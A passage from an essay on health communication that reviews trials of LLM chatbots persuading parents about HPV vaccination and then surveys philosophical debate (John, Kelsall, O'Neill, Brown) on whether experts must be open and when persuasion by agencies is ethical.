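In the fuller results published in 2026, with 1,297 parents, the chatty chatbot still had an effect after 15 days, but only the government material had one after 45 days, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). None of the interventions increased the number of children whose parents reported that their child had been vaccinated.

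Chatbots have done better in other trials. In Sehgal and colleagues' *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions by about 4 points more than a CDC brochure did. But parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure, while conversations with the chatbot averaged twelve minutes. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents* (Hou, 2025) reports a trial in Chinese schools that measured more than intentions. Among parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of those who got nothing. The parents with the chatbot could return with questions whenever they liked, which may matter more than three minutes of conversation. However, the trial didn't compare the chatbot with a good leaflet.

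These trials compare facts with emotion less cleanly than the trials of graphic warnings do. In Sehgal's trial, conversations that mentioned trusted experts and protecting the community were associated with higher intentions, and those that concentrated on evidence or safety with lower ones. But parents who were worried about safety probably asked about it, so the worry may explain the lower intentions. The trial does suggest that an ordinary, factual text can work about as well as a chatbot built to persuade. An agency that thinks facts never persuade anyone should at least try giving people three minutes to read a factual text.

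### Whether experts must be open

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Openness can leave the public knowing less, because many people have an idealised picture of science in which researchers always agree and never make awkward judgement calls. When they see how scientists really work, as they did when hackers released climate researchers' emails in 2009, they may stop believing sound results.

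John still proposes that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", which roughly means letting what they want people to believe or do determine what they assert. This standard is stricter than it first seems. It permits a climate scientist to keep quiet about a messy argument in the laboratory, but it is hard to see how it could permit an expert to base a herd-immunity figure on opinion polls.

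Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position and calls it epistemic paternalism, meaning paternalism about what people believe. Moore (2018) was reminded of the doctors in 1961 who wouldn't tell patients they had cancer. He says that experts often distrust the public, and that this is at least as important as the public distrust of experts we often hear about. Cholbi's point about mistrust also applies, because an official who hides the weak evidence for a policy doesn't trust people to weigh it.

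*Lying increases trust in science* accepts much of John's diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. It argues that openness raises trust when the news is good but lowers it when the news is bad, so the surest way to be trusted would be to lie. To change this, it recommends teaching people that science is fallible, so that they don't feel betrayed when scientists admit a mistake. Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust in the authorities, which suggests that the public may be more ready for this lesson than the paper assumes.

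The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks we should want people to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, and that people worry too much about how to increase trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argued that deception is the main threat to trust and that demands for transparency do little to prevent it. People who know that everything they write will be published may write more evasively, and publishing more documents doesn't help readers who can't judge them. Speakers can help by being honest, competent and reliable, and by giving audiences evidence of this that they can check.

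O'Neill and John agree that publishing everything isn't the answer, but they disagree about what an expert should do when an honest statement would reduce people's trust. John sees the loss of trust as a reason to consider saying less, while O'Neill thinks trust that depends on people not knowing something is misplaced, so the expert shouldn't try to keep it. Her view better fits the evidence on eye protection, where people who learned that the research was poor relied on it less. John's better fits the leaked emails, where people learned something true and drew the wrong conclusion from it. An agency could respond to that risk by explaining what the awkward fact means, which takes more effort than hiding it but can still succeed if the fact leaks.

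A health agency may still take sides. In *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, Rossi and Yudell (2012) examine the ethical objections to persuading the public and conclude that persuasion is wrong in some circumstances but not in itself. Brown replies that philosophers reach such verdicts too easily because they define persuasion as giving reasons, when real persuaders mainly give the reasons that favor their own side. She still allows agencies to recommend things, since most people want to know what experts advise, but she objects to persuasion that looks like neutral information. Readers expect a health leaflet to mention the drawbacks of what it recommends, which they don't expect of a used-car salesman.

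Some people may discount what health agencies say because they expect spin. Brown thinks this makes slanted messages less wrong but doesn't excuse them, because misleading someone who expects honesty is worse than being honest with someone who expects spin. Oxman and colleagues would let authorities persuade people when they are confident that the benefits outweigh the harms and that most well-informed people would agree with their reasons. They would also require authorities to publish those reasons and not distort the evidence. A campaign against smoking could easily meet these conditions, but the ministry's posters about blindness couldn't, since well-informed people would know that the threat was false.
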